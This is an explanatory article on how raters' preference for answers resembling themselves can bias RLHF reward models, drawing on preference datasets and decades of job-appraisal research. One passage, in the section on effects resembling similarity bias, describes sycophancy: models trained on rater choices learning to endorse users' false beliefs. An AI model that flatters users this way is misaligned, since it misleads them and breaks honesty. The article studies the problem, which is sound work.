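# Rater similarity bias in human preference data

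## How people's comparisons train a reward model

Rater similarity bias is people's tendency to rate something more favourably than its quality warrants because it resembles them, for example in opinions, writing style or dialect. Organizational psychologists have studied this tendency for decades in managers who appraise employees and interviewers who choose among applicants. Developers train language models partly on human preference data, which are records of which AI answer a rater preferred among two or more. If raters favour answers that sound like them, training may pass that preference on to the model.

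Developers usually use such records to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. The researchers started with a model that had already learned to predict text, trained it to imitate good answers written by people, and then had people compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives practical reasons for switching to comparisons: qualities such as tone and politeness have no single correct answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

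### From one choice to a score

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 said that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions change and the latest sources were worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, while Flan-T5-XXL's was years out of date. GPT-4's answer was also longer and more cautious, and the record does not show which of these differences led to the rater's choice.

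A reward model turns many such records into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that puts out a single number, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt:

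P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a rater picks one answer over the other depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 raters in 100 will choose Ramaphosa. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores until the human-written answers averaged 0.

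Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the error is 0.20 if the rater picks Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the rater picks Zuma. Each adjustment raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, with a larger change when the model gave the choice a lower probability. If 100 people judged one pair and 70 of them chose the same answer, the best-fitting score gap would be the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. A score gap therefore describes how the people who did the judging would vote, and does not take their reasons into account.

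Few real pairs get 100 votes, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so the reward model has to generalise from one pair to another. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues give, the language model converts each answer into a long list of numbers representing its features (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' lists. A feature that winning answers tend to share gains weight, whether it is accuracy, length or a turn of phrase the raters would use themselves.

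To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their training set covered about 33,000 prompts. They also split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, against 72.4% for the raters whose choices were used in training. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned was not specific to individual raters. But all five groups came from the same pool, so the test would not have detected a leaning that the whole pool shared.

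### From the score to a trained model

The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers while the loop runs. InstructGPT's training went through 256,000 rounds of this loop.

A reward model is reliable only for the sort of text it has seen raters compare. Without a brake, the policy can wander off into repetitive or overblown text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy's goal becomes the highest possible average of

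r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. If the policy makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token answer twice as likely as the starting model did, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.39. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than that. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so a mistaken score can still move the policy the wrong way.

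*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves this objective exactly, which removes the need for a separate reward model. In the solution, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the raters' choices, including any leanings in them.

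### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, selecting them partly for how closely their judgments matched the researchers' own. In a screening test, candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech for.

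Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the group did not represent the people who would use the models. Pairs of raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77%.

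Collecting comparisons has since become an industry. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes how a developer signs a contract with a data vendor and negotiates detailed instructions for the raters. A small contract, around $500,000, might bring weekly batches of data over six weeks. The early batches serve largely for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw out more of their data than of later batches. Raters often mark their preference on a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss before training. Companies also collect choices from their users, as OpenAI has done by showing two ChatGPT answers side by side. Lambert considers collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and for most commercial models outsiders cannot find out who judged the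 answers.

The score r(y) in the standard formula has no term for the rater, so the formula ignores differences between raters even when the developer knows them well. Liu and colleagues note that it treats everyone as having the same underlying preferences. One common fix multiplies the score gap by a reliability number for each rater. With the gap of 1.5 from the earlier example, a rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks the higher-scoring answer 68% of the time instead of 82%. This can describe a careless or inexpert rater, but not one who consistently prefers the other answer, because any positive reliability still makes the higher-scoring answer the more likely choice. Richer models let the score itself vary with the rater, but they need data that record who made each choice.

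### Two datasets that keep the rater

Many datasets do not preserve that information, and some discard disagreement on purpose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large open dataset of human comparisons, gathered three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This filter removes careless work, but it also removes disagreement that would be useful for studying the raters.

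For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online survey platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant filled in a questionnaire on demographics, with space to describe their values in their own words, before holding up to six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were meant to be about something that reflected the participant's values, and two were meant to be about a subject on which people in the participant's community disagree. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. These ratings are easy to turn into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one.

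The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to a pseudonymous rater and that rater's profile. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, which left raters free to follow their own taste. They also instructed the models to keep to 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. The sample includes groups matched to census figures for the United Kingdom and the United States, but as a whole it skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Research on similarity is also harder because participants wrote their own prompts. Two people seldom judged the same pair of answers, so a difference between two groups' ratings may come from what they asked about.

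MultiPref, which has far fewer raters, avoids that difficulty. It holds 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on extracting more information from preference data. Four people judged every pair: two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The 227 raters averaged about 184 judgments each. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), they compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall preference. They could call a tie, and did so in about 26% of the judgments that *ResponseRank* examined. They also marked whether the better answer was much or only slightly better, and most of the prompts came from real users, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports.

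MultiPref's labels include rater IDs, so researchers can follow one person across many pairs. *RE-PO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable labels, used these IDs to estimate each rater's reliability. It found that most raters were reliable, but its method discounted the choices of a noticeable minority. A low estimate may mean that a rater clicked through carelessly, or that they had consistent tastes that few other raters shared.

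### Human and AI feedback in 2026

Developers still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic writes in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as drawing on data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, work by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data, but does not explicitly mention comparisons.

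In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a capable language model replaces the human rater and picks the better answer. An influential early example was Constitutional AI, in which a model revised its own answers using written principles and an AI evaluator then chose between pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost, although many systems keep some human judgments as a reference point. Mathematics and programming tasks often need neither human nor AI judges, because software can check whether an answer is right or whether code runs. These checks do not cover tone, style or general helpfulness, so developers still depend on someone's preferences for those.

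Developers increasingly use AI models to supervise training. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because it is so hard to collect, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. Companies also buy human comparisons to evaluate models. Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers, reached a revenue rate of about $100 million a year within about eight months of starting to sell these tests to companies, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*. Switching to AI judges does not necessarily remove human raters' biases, since the judges may have learned from human comparisons.

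Whatever its source, the training signal ends up as one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length among the things a reward model combines in that number, along with the rater's psychology and culture. The person who preferred the answer about Ramaphosa may have wanted the right name, but may also have liked its careful, qualified way of speaking because it was their own. The score may therefore partly measure how much an answer resembles the people who judged it.

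## What similarity bias is and when it counts as error

When a rater picks the answer that sounds like them, the choice may reflect a bias, but the answer may also be better, or the rater may simply like it more. A small model of how people score answers helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose rater i privately gives answer y the score

u_i(y) = q(y) + a_i + b_i · s(i, y) + t_i(y) + e_i(y)

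Here q(y) is the answer's quality by the task's standard, and the leniency a_i is the rater's habit of scoring everything high or low. The similarity s(i, y) runs from 0, for an answer nothing like the rater, to 1, for one the rater could have written. The rater gives similarity a weight b_i, knowingly or not. The term t_i(y) covers the rater's other personal tastes, and e_i(y) is noise, such as a lapse of attention. Similarity bias is the term b_i · s(i, y) when b_i is positive. Some raters may have a negative b_i, such as people who were taught at school that their dialect does not belong in writing.

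### What comparisons remove and what they leave

A rater who compares two answers responds to the difference between their scores:

u_i(y) − u_i(y′) = [q(y) − q(y′)] + b_i[s(i, y) − s(i, y′)] + [t_i(y) − t_i(y′)] + [e_i(y) − e_i(y′)]

The leniency a_i cancels because it is part of both scores. A harsh rater who would give two answers 3 and 5 makes the same choice as a generous one who would give them 7 and 9. Reward model scores have no natural zero for the same reason. The slider ratings in PRISM contain each participant's leniency, and converting them to comparisons removes it.

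Similarity cancels out only if both answers resemble the rater equally. Suppose y′ is the better answer by 0.5, but y is more similar to the rater's own writing (0.9 against 0.2). If b_i is 1, similarity adds 0.7 in favour of y, which puts y ahead by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, and with no other difference in taste, the rater picks the worse answer 55% of the time instead of the 38% expected without the bias. The bias can have the most effect when two answers differ in dialect, tone or politics, and little when both come from one model that writes the same way each time.

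The bias cannot be detected from one rater's choices alone, because the rater would also choose y 55% of the time if y were truly better by 0.2. Detecting it requires either an independent measure of quality or several raters who judge the same answers but resemble them to different degrees.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses the second approach. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's earlier name, predict the rating that user u gives to note n as

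r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. The last term is large when the rater and the note have similar viewpoints. The software infers these viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The pilot produced about 160,000 ratings in its first 45 weeks. The fitting procedure penalises large values of i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint numbers, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), so it tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint where possible. In the core version of the algorithm, a note counts as helpful if i_n reaches 0.40. X has since added more models and filters, but its publication rule still relies on i_n, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports.

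The match with the similarity model is close but not exact. The viewpoint term captures any pattern of shared liking, whether or not the raters resemble what they like, and i_n measures quality only as appeal across the viewpoints these raters hold.

### Kinds of similarity

An answer can resemble a rater by stating a conclusion the rater already holds, or by sharing the rater's writing style, such as short sentences or frequent hedging. It can also use the rater's dialect or convey a similar personality, as a chatty answer does to a sociable rater. Finally, it can suggest that it comes from the rater's own group, for example by assuming that the reader celebrates Eid. Each kind of similarity may have its own weight, so a fuller model would replace b_i · s(i, y) with a weighted sum over the kinds.

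Some kinds of similarity probably influence raters much more than others. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 people, in which participants clearly preferred AI assistants that shared their opinions but showed little or no preference for assistants that shared their personality. Dialect can influence raters through dislike of the unfamiliar as well as liking for the familiar. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found non-Black raters were more likely than Black raters to label African American English as toxic.

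Researchers can also measure s(i, y) in two ways. Perceived similarity is how similar the rater feels the answer is to them, and measured similarity is rated by an outside judge or computed with a metric. Perceived similarity is easy to collect by asking the rater, but a rater who already likes an answer may come to see it as more like themselves, in which case liking causes the perceived similarity instead of resulting from it.

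### Effects that look like similarity bias

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their ratings of its separate qualities. A rater who likes an answer because it is in their own dialect may also rate it as more truthful, so the halo effect can spread similarity bias from one rating question to another. But an attractive layout could also raise the truthfulness rating, and that would be a halo effect without similarity bias.

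Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. Similarity bias is a tendency of the rater, who may not be the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and measure how strongly raters favour answers that endorse the belief over answers that correct it. Raters may favour endorsement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they know the belief is false. Or they may hold the belief themselves and prefer the answer that matches it, which the paper calls self-agreement. Prompts from both sides of an issue can separate the two causes. A rater who values supportiveness will favour answers that agree with the user on either side, while a rater who favours their own view will favour answers that agree with users who share it and contradict users who don't.

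If raters write their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, the user and the rater are the same person and the two effects merge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such data produces more sycophantic models than training on the choices of independent raters.

Ease of reading is harder to separate from similarity, because people generally find familiar wording easier to follow. Clarity matters because readers may disregard a well-sourced note if it is hard to read, as Wojcik and colleagues point out. A sentence that is clearer to every reader deserves a higher q(y). If it is clearer only to people who share the rater's dialect, the advantage comes from similarity, and whether it should count depends on who will read the answer.

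Similarity often comes with expertise. A speaker of Nigerian English can notice unnatural phrasing in it that an outsider would miss, and a tax lawyer can catch a mistake in tax advice. In the model, expertise reduces the noise e_i(y), while bias shifts the score. When an answer in the rater's own dialect or field is poor, an expert scores it lower than an outsider would, but a biased rater scores it higher.

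Raters also differ in ordinary taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example that one user may want a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. A rater who writes briefly but enjoys long answers has a taste, t_i(y), unrelated to similarity. But many people presumably write the way they like to read, and for them the taste and similarity terms are correlated. Separating the two requires a sample of the rater's own writing or opinions, since the choices alone show only what the rater likes.

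### Four hard cases

When someone compares answers to set up an assistant for personal use, the goal is to learn what that person wants, so a preference for their own writing style is part of what the comparisons should capture. But if they choose wrong advice about a tax deadline because it sounds like them, they have made a mistake by their own standards.

When a rater instead chooses on behalf of all users, the target should include the users' own similarity preferences. Let D_i be the rater's similarity term in the comparison, b_i[s(i, y) − s(i, y′)]. If the aim is to record the average user's preference, the rater's error is D_i minus the average D among users, so a leaning that users share does little harm. A rater with a D of 0.7 is off by only 0.1 if the average user's D is 0.6, but by the full 0.7 if it is zero.

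Developers can ask raters to set their own preferences aside. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked raters how many people out of ten would choose each answer. Someone who liked answer A could still report that only two in ten would choose it. The researchers found that this question gave more reliable results than asking for personal preferences. The method depends on how well raters know other people's tastes, and some may assume too readily that others share theirs.

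Suppose a Nigerian user asks for help with a letter. One answer uses "colour" and "organise", the other uses American spelling, and a Nigerian rater prefers the first. That answer resembles the rater, but it also suits the user, so the preference is a sound judgment of quality. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) require this kind of judgment from people who rate search results. Raters must know the local language well and represent the cultural standards of their area, but must not rate by their personal opinions or political views. One test is to change the user. If the rater still prefers "colour" when the user is in Texas, similarity is a more likely explanation than quality.

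In the last case, a conservative and a liberal rater compare two summaries of a policy on rent control, and each prefers the one closer to their own view. If the task is to judge accuracy and balance, at least one of them is probably wrong, and both may be. But both answers are useful if the task is to find out which summary each group of readers would trust. Raters' politics can also give them relevant expertise, since each may notice when a summary misstates an argument from their own side. Even when clearly told to judge balance, the two may honestly disagree about which facts a balanced summary has to include.

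### Preference or measurement error

Researchers disagree about how to handle differences between raters in general. Many treat them as preferences that a model should represent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarizes research that traces disagreement to ambiguous language, differing interpretations and differing values, as well as error. Padmakumar and colleagues showed the harm of ignoring such differences, using 150 pairs of answers and a popular open reward model. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with raters' estimates of what users would prefer when prompts had a single correct answer, but only 0.57 when prompts had several good answers.

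Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build these differences into the reward model. They use the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed. It places answers in a space, gives each rater a point a in that space, and predicts that the rater will choose whichever answer is nearer. With squared distances, the advantage of y over y′ is

‖y′ − a‖² − ‖y − a‖² = (‖y′‖² − ‖y‖²) + 2a · (y − y′)

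The part in brackets on the right is the same for every rater, like quality. The rest depends on how well each answer matches this rater's ideal point, like similarity. The length of *a* cancels, as leniency did. An ideal point represents what a rater wants, which may differ from what the rater is like, but the structure is almost the same as in Community Notes. PAL uses the match between person and answer to predict what each person will choose, while Community Notes estimates the match in order to remove its effect. The mathematics works equally well for both purposes, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

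Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many recorded choices are not preferences at all. They draw on six decades of research into surveys and decisions. People asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers, which suggests that they had no settled opinion to report. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Raters may also understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

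Ghafouri and colleagues accept that genuine preferences exist, particularly where one answer is clearly better, and propose checking whether raters give the same response at different times and under different wordings. These checks could easily miss similarity bias, because a rater who always favours their own dialect will do so each time. They acknowledge the same limitation for raters who consistently read "helpful" in an unusual way. A stable choice therefore may not be based on the quality the rater was asked to judge.

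Whether similarity bias counts as error depends on whose preference the data is meant to record. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what raters believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one written standard. They consider neither superior in itself, but warn that a dataset built without choosing between them serves neither purpose. In their experiment, three groups of 20 people judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.20 among people who gave their personal view, 0.15 among those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The short definition was not enough to make people apply a shared standard, and even detailed guidelines can reflect the leanings of whoever wrote them.

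Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should defer to raters in the first place. They may be extending the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may be giving evidence, either about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Each purpose implies a different verdict on similarity:

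| Purpose of the choices | Who should judge | Effect of the raters' similarity preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgments | People who judge as the designers would | Error, unless the designers share them |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Error |
| Give evidence about a population's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the population well | Part of the result if the sample is representative, otherwise error |
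| Decide on the public's behalf | A random, representative group | Part of the decision, within reasonable limits |

InstructGPT mostly fits the purpose of extending the designers' judgments. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters for agreement with themselves. Coyne observes that designers with this purpose should expect their raters to resemble them. By contrast, Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work as using ratings as evidence. Its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

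Instructions to raters seldom make the purpose of the ratings clear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that this left them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Some raters may then choose for themselves while others choose for the public, so the dataset mixes legitimate preferences with errors and doesn't record which are which.

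### The argument from raters to models

The concern that similarity bias shapes AI models, and that employers' experience can help, rests on four claims:

1. Raters favour answers that resemble them, beyond what the answers' quality warrants.
2. Pooling many raters' choices does not cancel this tendency.
3. Reward models learn what remains, and training passes it on to the policy.
4. Methods developed for job appraisal and hiring reduce the bias.

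Any of these claims could be wrong. Raters might respond to similarity only when two answers are equally good, or different raters' biases might cancel out. A reward model might not learn a cue as subtle as dialect, and interviewing techniques might not help much when raters compare text.

A small leaning among some raters could affect a reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a parallel case in which stress, rather than similarity, shifts raters' choices. Suppose a fifth of judgments come from people under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer over an equally good plain one. The share choosing the comforting answer rises from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores it 0.12 higher than the plain one. Hiring more raters under the same conditions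 would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not bring it back to 50%. The numbers are illustrative and the stress effect is a hypothesis, but the calculation applies to any leaning that enough raters share.

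## How much of a job performance rating reflects the rater

Many companies ask several people to rate the same employee, so researchers have decades of data on how much raters differ. In a 360-degree review, a manager's bosses, peers and subordinates all fill in the same questionnaire, usually to help the manager develop. When two bosses disagree about one manager, the manager's ability cannot fully explain both ratings. Researchers use such disagreements to estimate how much of a rating depends on the rater.

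### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose a boss gives Dana 4 out of 5 for leadership. Researchers treat the rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = general performance + performance on this dimension + rater's role + idiosyncratic rater effect + random error

Everyone tends to rate Dana higher on everything if she is good at her job in general, and higher on leadership if she is especially good at leading. Bosses as a group may also see her differently from subordinates, which is the effect of the rater's role. The idiosyncratic rater effect is whatever one boss's ratings of Dana share with each other but not with other people's ratings of her, including the boss's leniency and the halo of a good or bad overall impression. Random error covers the rest, such as a misread question.

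Correlations between ratings indicate how much of a rating reflects the rater. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) analysed ratings of 22,420 managers on leadership, technical work and dealing with people. Two people's ratings of the same manager had an average correlation of 0.15 when they rated different dimensions and 0.21 when they rated the same one. But one person's ratings of a manager on two different dimensions had a correlation of 0.81.

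If we assume the parts are independent and ignore role, these three numbers give a rough split of the variance in ratings. Variance measures how widely ratings spread around their average. General performance, which is what different raters' scores share across different dimensions, accounts for 0.15 of it. Rating the same dimension adds 0.06 and having the same rater adds 0.66, which leaves 0.13 for error. The rater's part is more than four times as large as general performance.

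### Estimates from 360-degree reviews

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) estimated all five parts in samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Idiosyncratic rater effects accounted for 62% of the variance in the larger sample and 53% in the smaller one. The managers' general and dimension-specific performance together accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. That leaves about 6% and 4% for the rater's role, although Hoffman and colleagues cite an average of 8%. Scullen and colleagues found small role effects in the ratings by bosses and subordinates, and none in those by peers.

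Two of the three researchers had already worked on a similar study. *Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings* (Mount, Judge and colleagues, 1998) tested which of five statistical models best fitted the ratings of 2,350 managers. The best-fitting model had a separate factor for each of the seven raters, plus three for the dimensions of performance. The idiosyncratic share in that model was 71% or 72%, but the model had no separate factor for role, so this share included anything that two bosses had in common as bosses.

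Hoffman and colleagues thought that this comparison had been unfair to role. The competing model with role factors assumed that two bosses had identical general impressions of a manager, when in practice their impressions would only overlap. They built a model that allowed partial overlap and applied it both to the 2,350 managers from the 1998 study and to their own 22,420. On average, idiosyncratic effects accounted for 55% of the variance and role for 22%. Performance on specific dimensions accounted for 7% and general performance for just 3.5%. The results varied with who was rating:

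| Rater | Idiosyncratic share, 2,350 managers | Idiosyncratic share, 22,420 managers | Role share, 2,350 managers | Role share, 22,420 managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 43% | 56% | 30% | 21% |
| Peer | 53% | 64% | 20% | 17% |
| Subordinate | 52% | 58% | 24% | 20% |
| Self | 69% | 70% | – | – |

Hoffman and colleagues attribute the disagreement over role partly to Scullen and colleagues' statistical method, which can count what people in one role share as the employee's performance. The studies are closer on the total for performance and shared perspective, which is 31% in Scullen and colleagues' study and 32% in Hoffman and colleagues'.

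*The Performance Appraisal Milieu* (Ellington and Wilson, 2017) cites estimates that, for supervisors alone, the idiosyncratic share of rating variance ranges from 43% to 58%. The 58% estimate comes from a 2012 study by O'Neill and colleagues, who divided the variance among employees, raters and the interactions between them. They also found that ratings depended on how familiar the rater was with the employee and how many employees the rater rated.

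### The claim that ratings mostly describe the rater

These studies became widely known through a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Most HR Data Is Bad Data* (Buckingham, 2015), which states that "61% of my rating of you is a reflection of me". The figure is the average of 71% from Mount and colleagues, 58% from Scullen and colleagues and 55% from Hoffman and colleagues. Buckingham founded TMBC, which sells management tools. TMBC's *Performance Pulse* (2021) names the idiosyncratic rater effect as one of two main reasons why ordinary ratings fail, then presents the company's product as the solution.

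The three results in the average are not independent. Hoffman and colleagues reused the 1998 data, and Scullen and colleagues probably did too for one of their samples, since it is the same size and the papers share two authors. The 71% also includes role effects. Buckingham wrote that no other factor explained more than 20% of the variance, but Hoffman and colleagues' average for role was 22%.

A share of variance is also easy to misread as a share of the rating itself. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, an idiosyncratic part that accounts for 61% of the variance has a standard deviation of 0.78 points (the square root of 0.61). The part that Scullen and colleagues attributed to performance, which averaged 23% of the variance, has a standard deviation of 0.48 points. The rater's part is therefore 1.6 times as large as the performance part, not 2.7 times as the percentages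 suggest. The phrase "a reflection of me" also implies that a rater's individual view contains no information about the employee, which Hoffman and colleagues considered an open question.

### How closely supervisors agree

Researchers also measure agreement directly, by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) combined earlier studies and found an average interrater reliability of 0.52 for overall performance. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* that about three-quarters of the people in the 1996 data came from a single study, but a separate analysis of European samples also found 0.52.

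When the same supervisor rated people on two occasions, the ratings correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.52 between two supervisors. On the simplest reading, the gap means that about 29% of the variance is a stable opinion that the other supervisor does not share. With an interrater reliability of 0.52, idiosyncratic effects and error together can account for at most 48% of the variance, so an idiosyncratic share of 58% cannot describe the same ratings. Agreement varies between datasets. In Hoffman and colleagues' larger sample, two bosses' ratings of the same dimension of performance correlated at only 0.28 to 0.36, though Salgado and Moscoso found that supervisors rate overall performance more consistently than narrower kinds.

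Ratings also tend to be less reliable when companies use them for decisions such as pay and promotion. Across 224 samples, Salgado and Moscoso estimated a reliability of 0.45 for these ratings and 0.61 for ratings that researchers collected for a study. A supervisor whose rating affects someone's pay may want to motivate that person or avoid a quarrel, and earlier research found such ratings more lenient and more prone to halo. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used a method that keeps very large studies from dominating the average. It estimates overall reliability at 0.65, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others, and advises against using any single average. The familiar 0.52 is therefore probably too low as a general estimate.

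### Whether disagreement is error

Researchers have long disputed whether differences between supervisors' ratings of the same employee should count as error. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, trace the dispute to an exchange in 2000. Murphy and DeShon saw no clear justification for treating all such differences as error, because raters see different behaviour. If one supervisor sees a charming but disorganised employee meet clients and another sees the same employee manage deliveries, a high rating from the first and a low rating from the second may both be accurate. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones held that interrater reliability was the only appropriate measure for their purpose of correcting the correlation between a hiring test and later job ratings. They attributed the differences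 between raters to leniency, halo, random slips and passing moods.

Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, make a case similar to Murphy and DeShon's, but for whole roles. They argue that bosses and subordinates may have different but equally valid views of a manager. Hoffman and colleagues' results fit this idea. After correction for measurement error, the shared view of bosses correlated at 0.86 with that of peers, but only at 0.55 with that of subordinates, who are further away in the hierarchy. However, people at neighbouring levels may also share interests and prejudices.

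Better evidence comes from jobs where two raters watch the same person at the same time. Jackson and colleagues cite 2014 work in which Burke and colleagues provisionally put the reliability of such ratings at about 0.80. This suggests that much of the usual disagreement between raters comes from seeing different things, although the occupations studied, such as health care and workplace safety, may also have clearer standards than management does.

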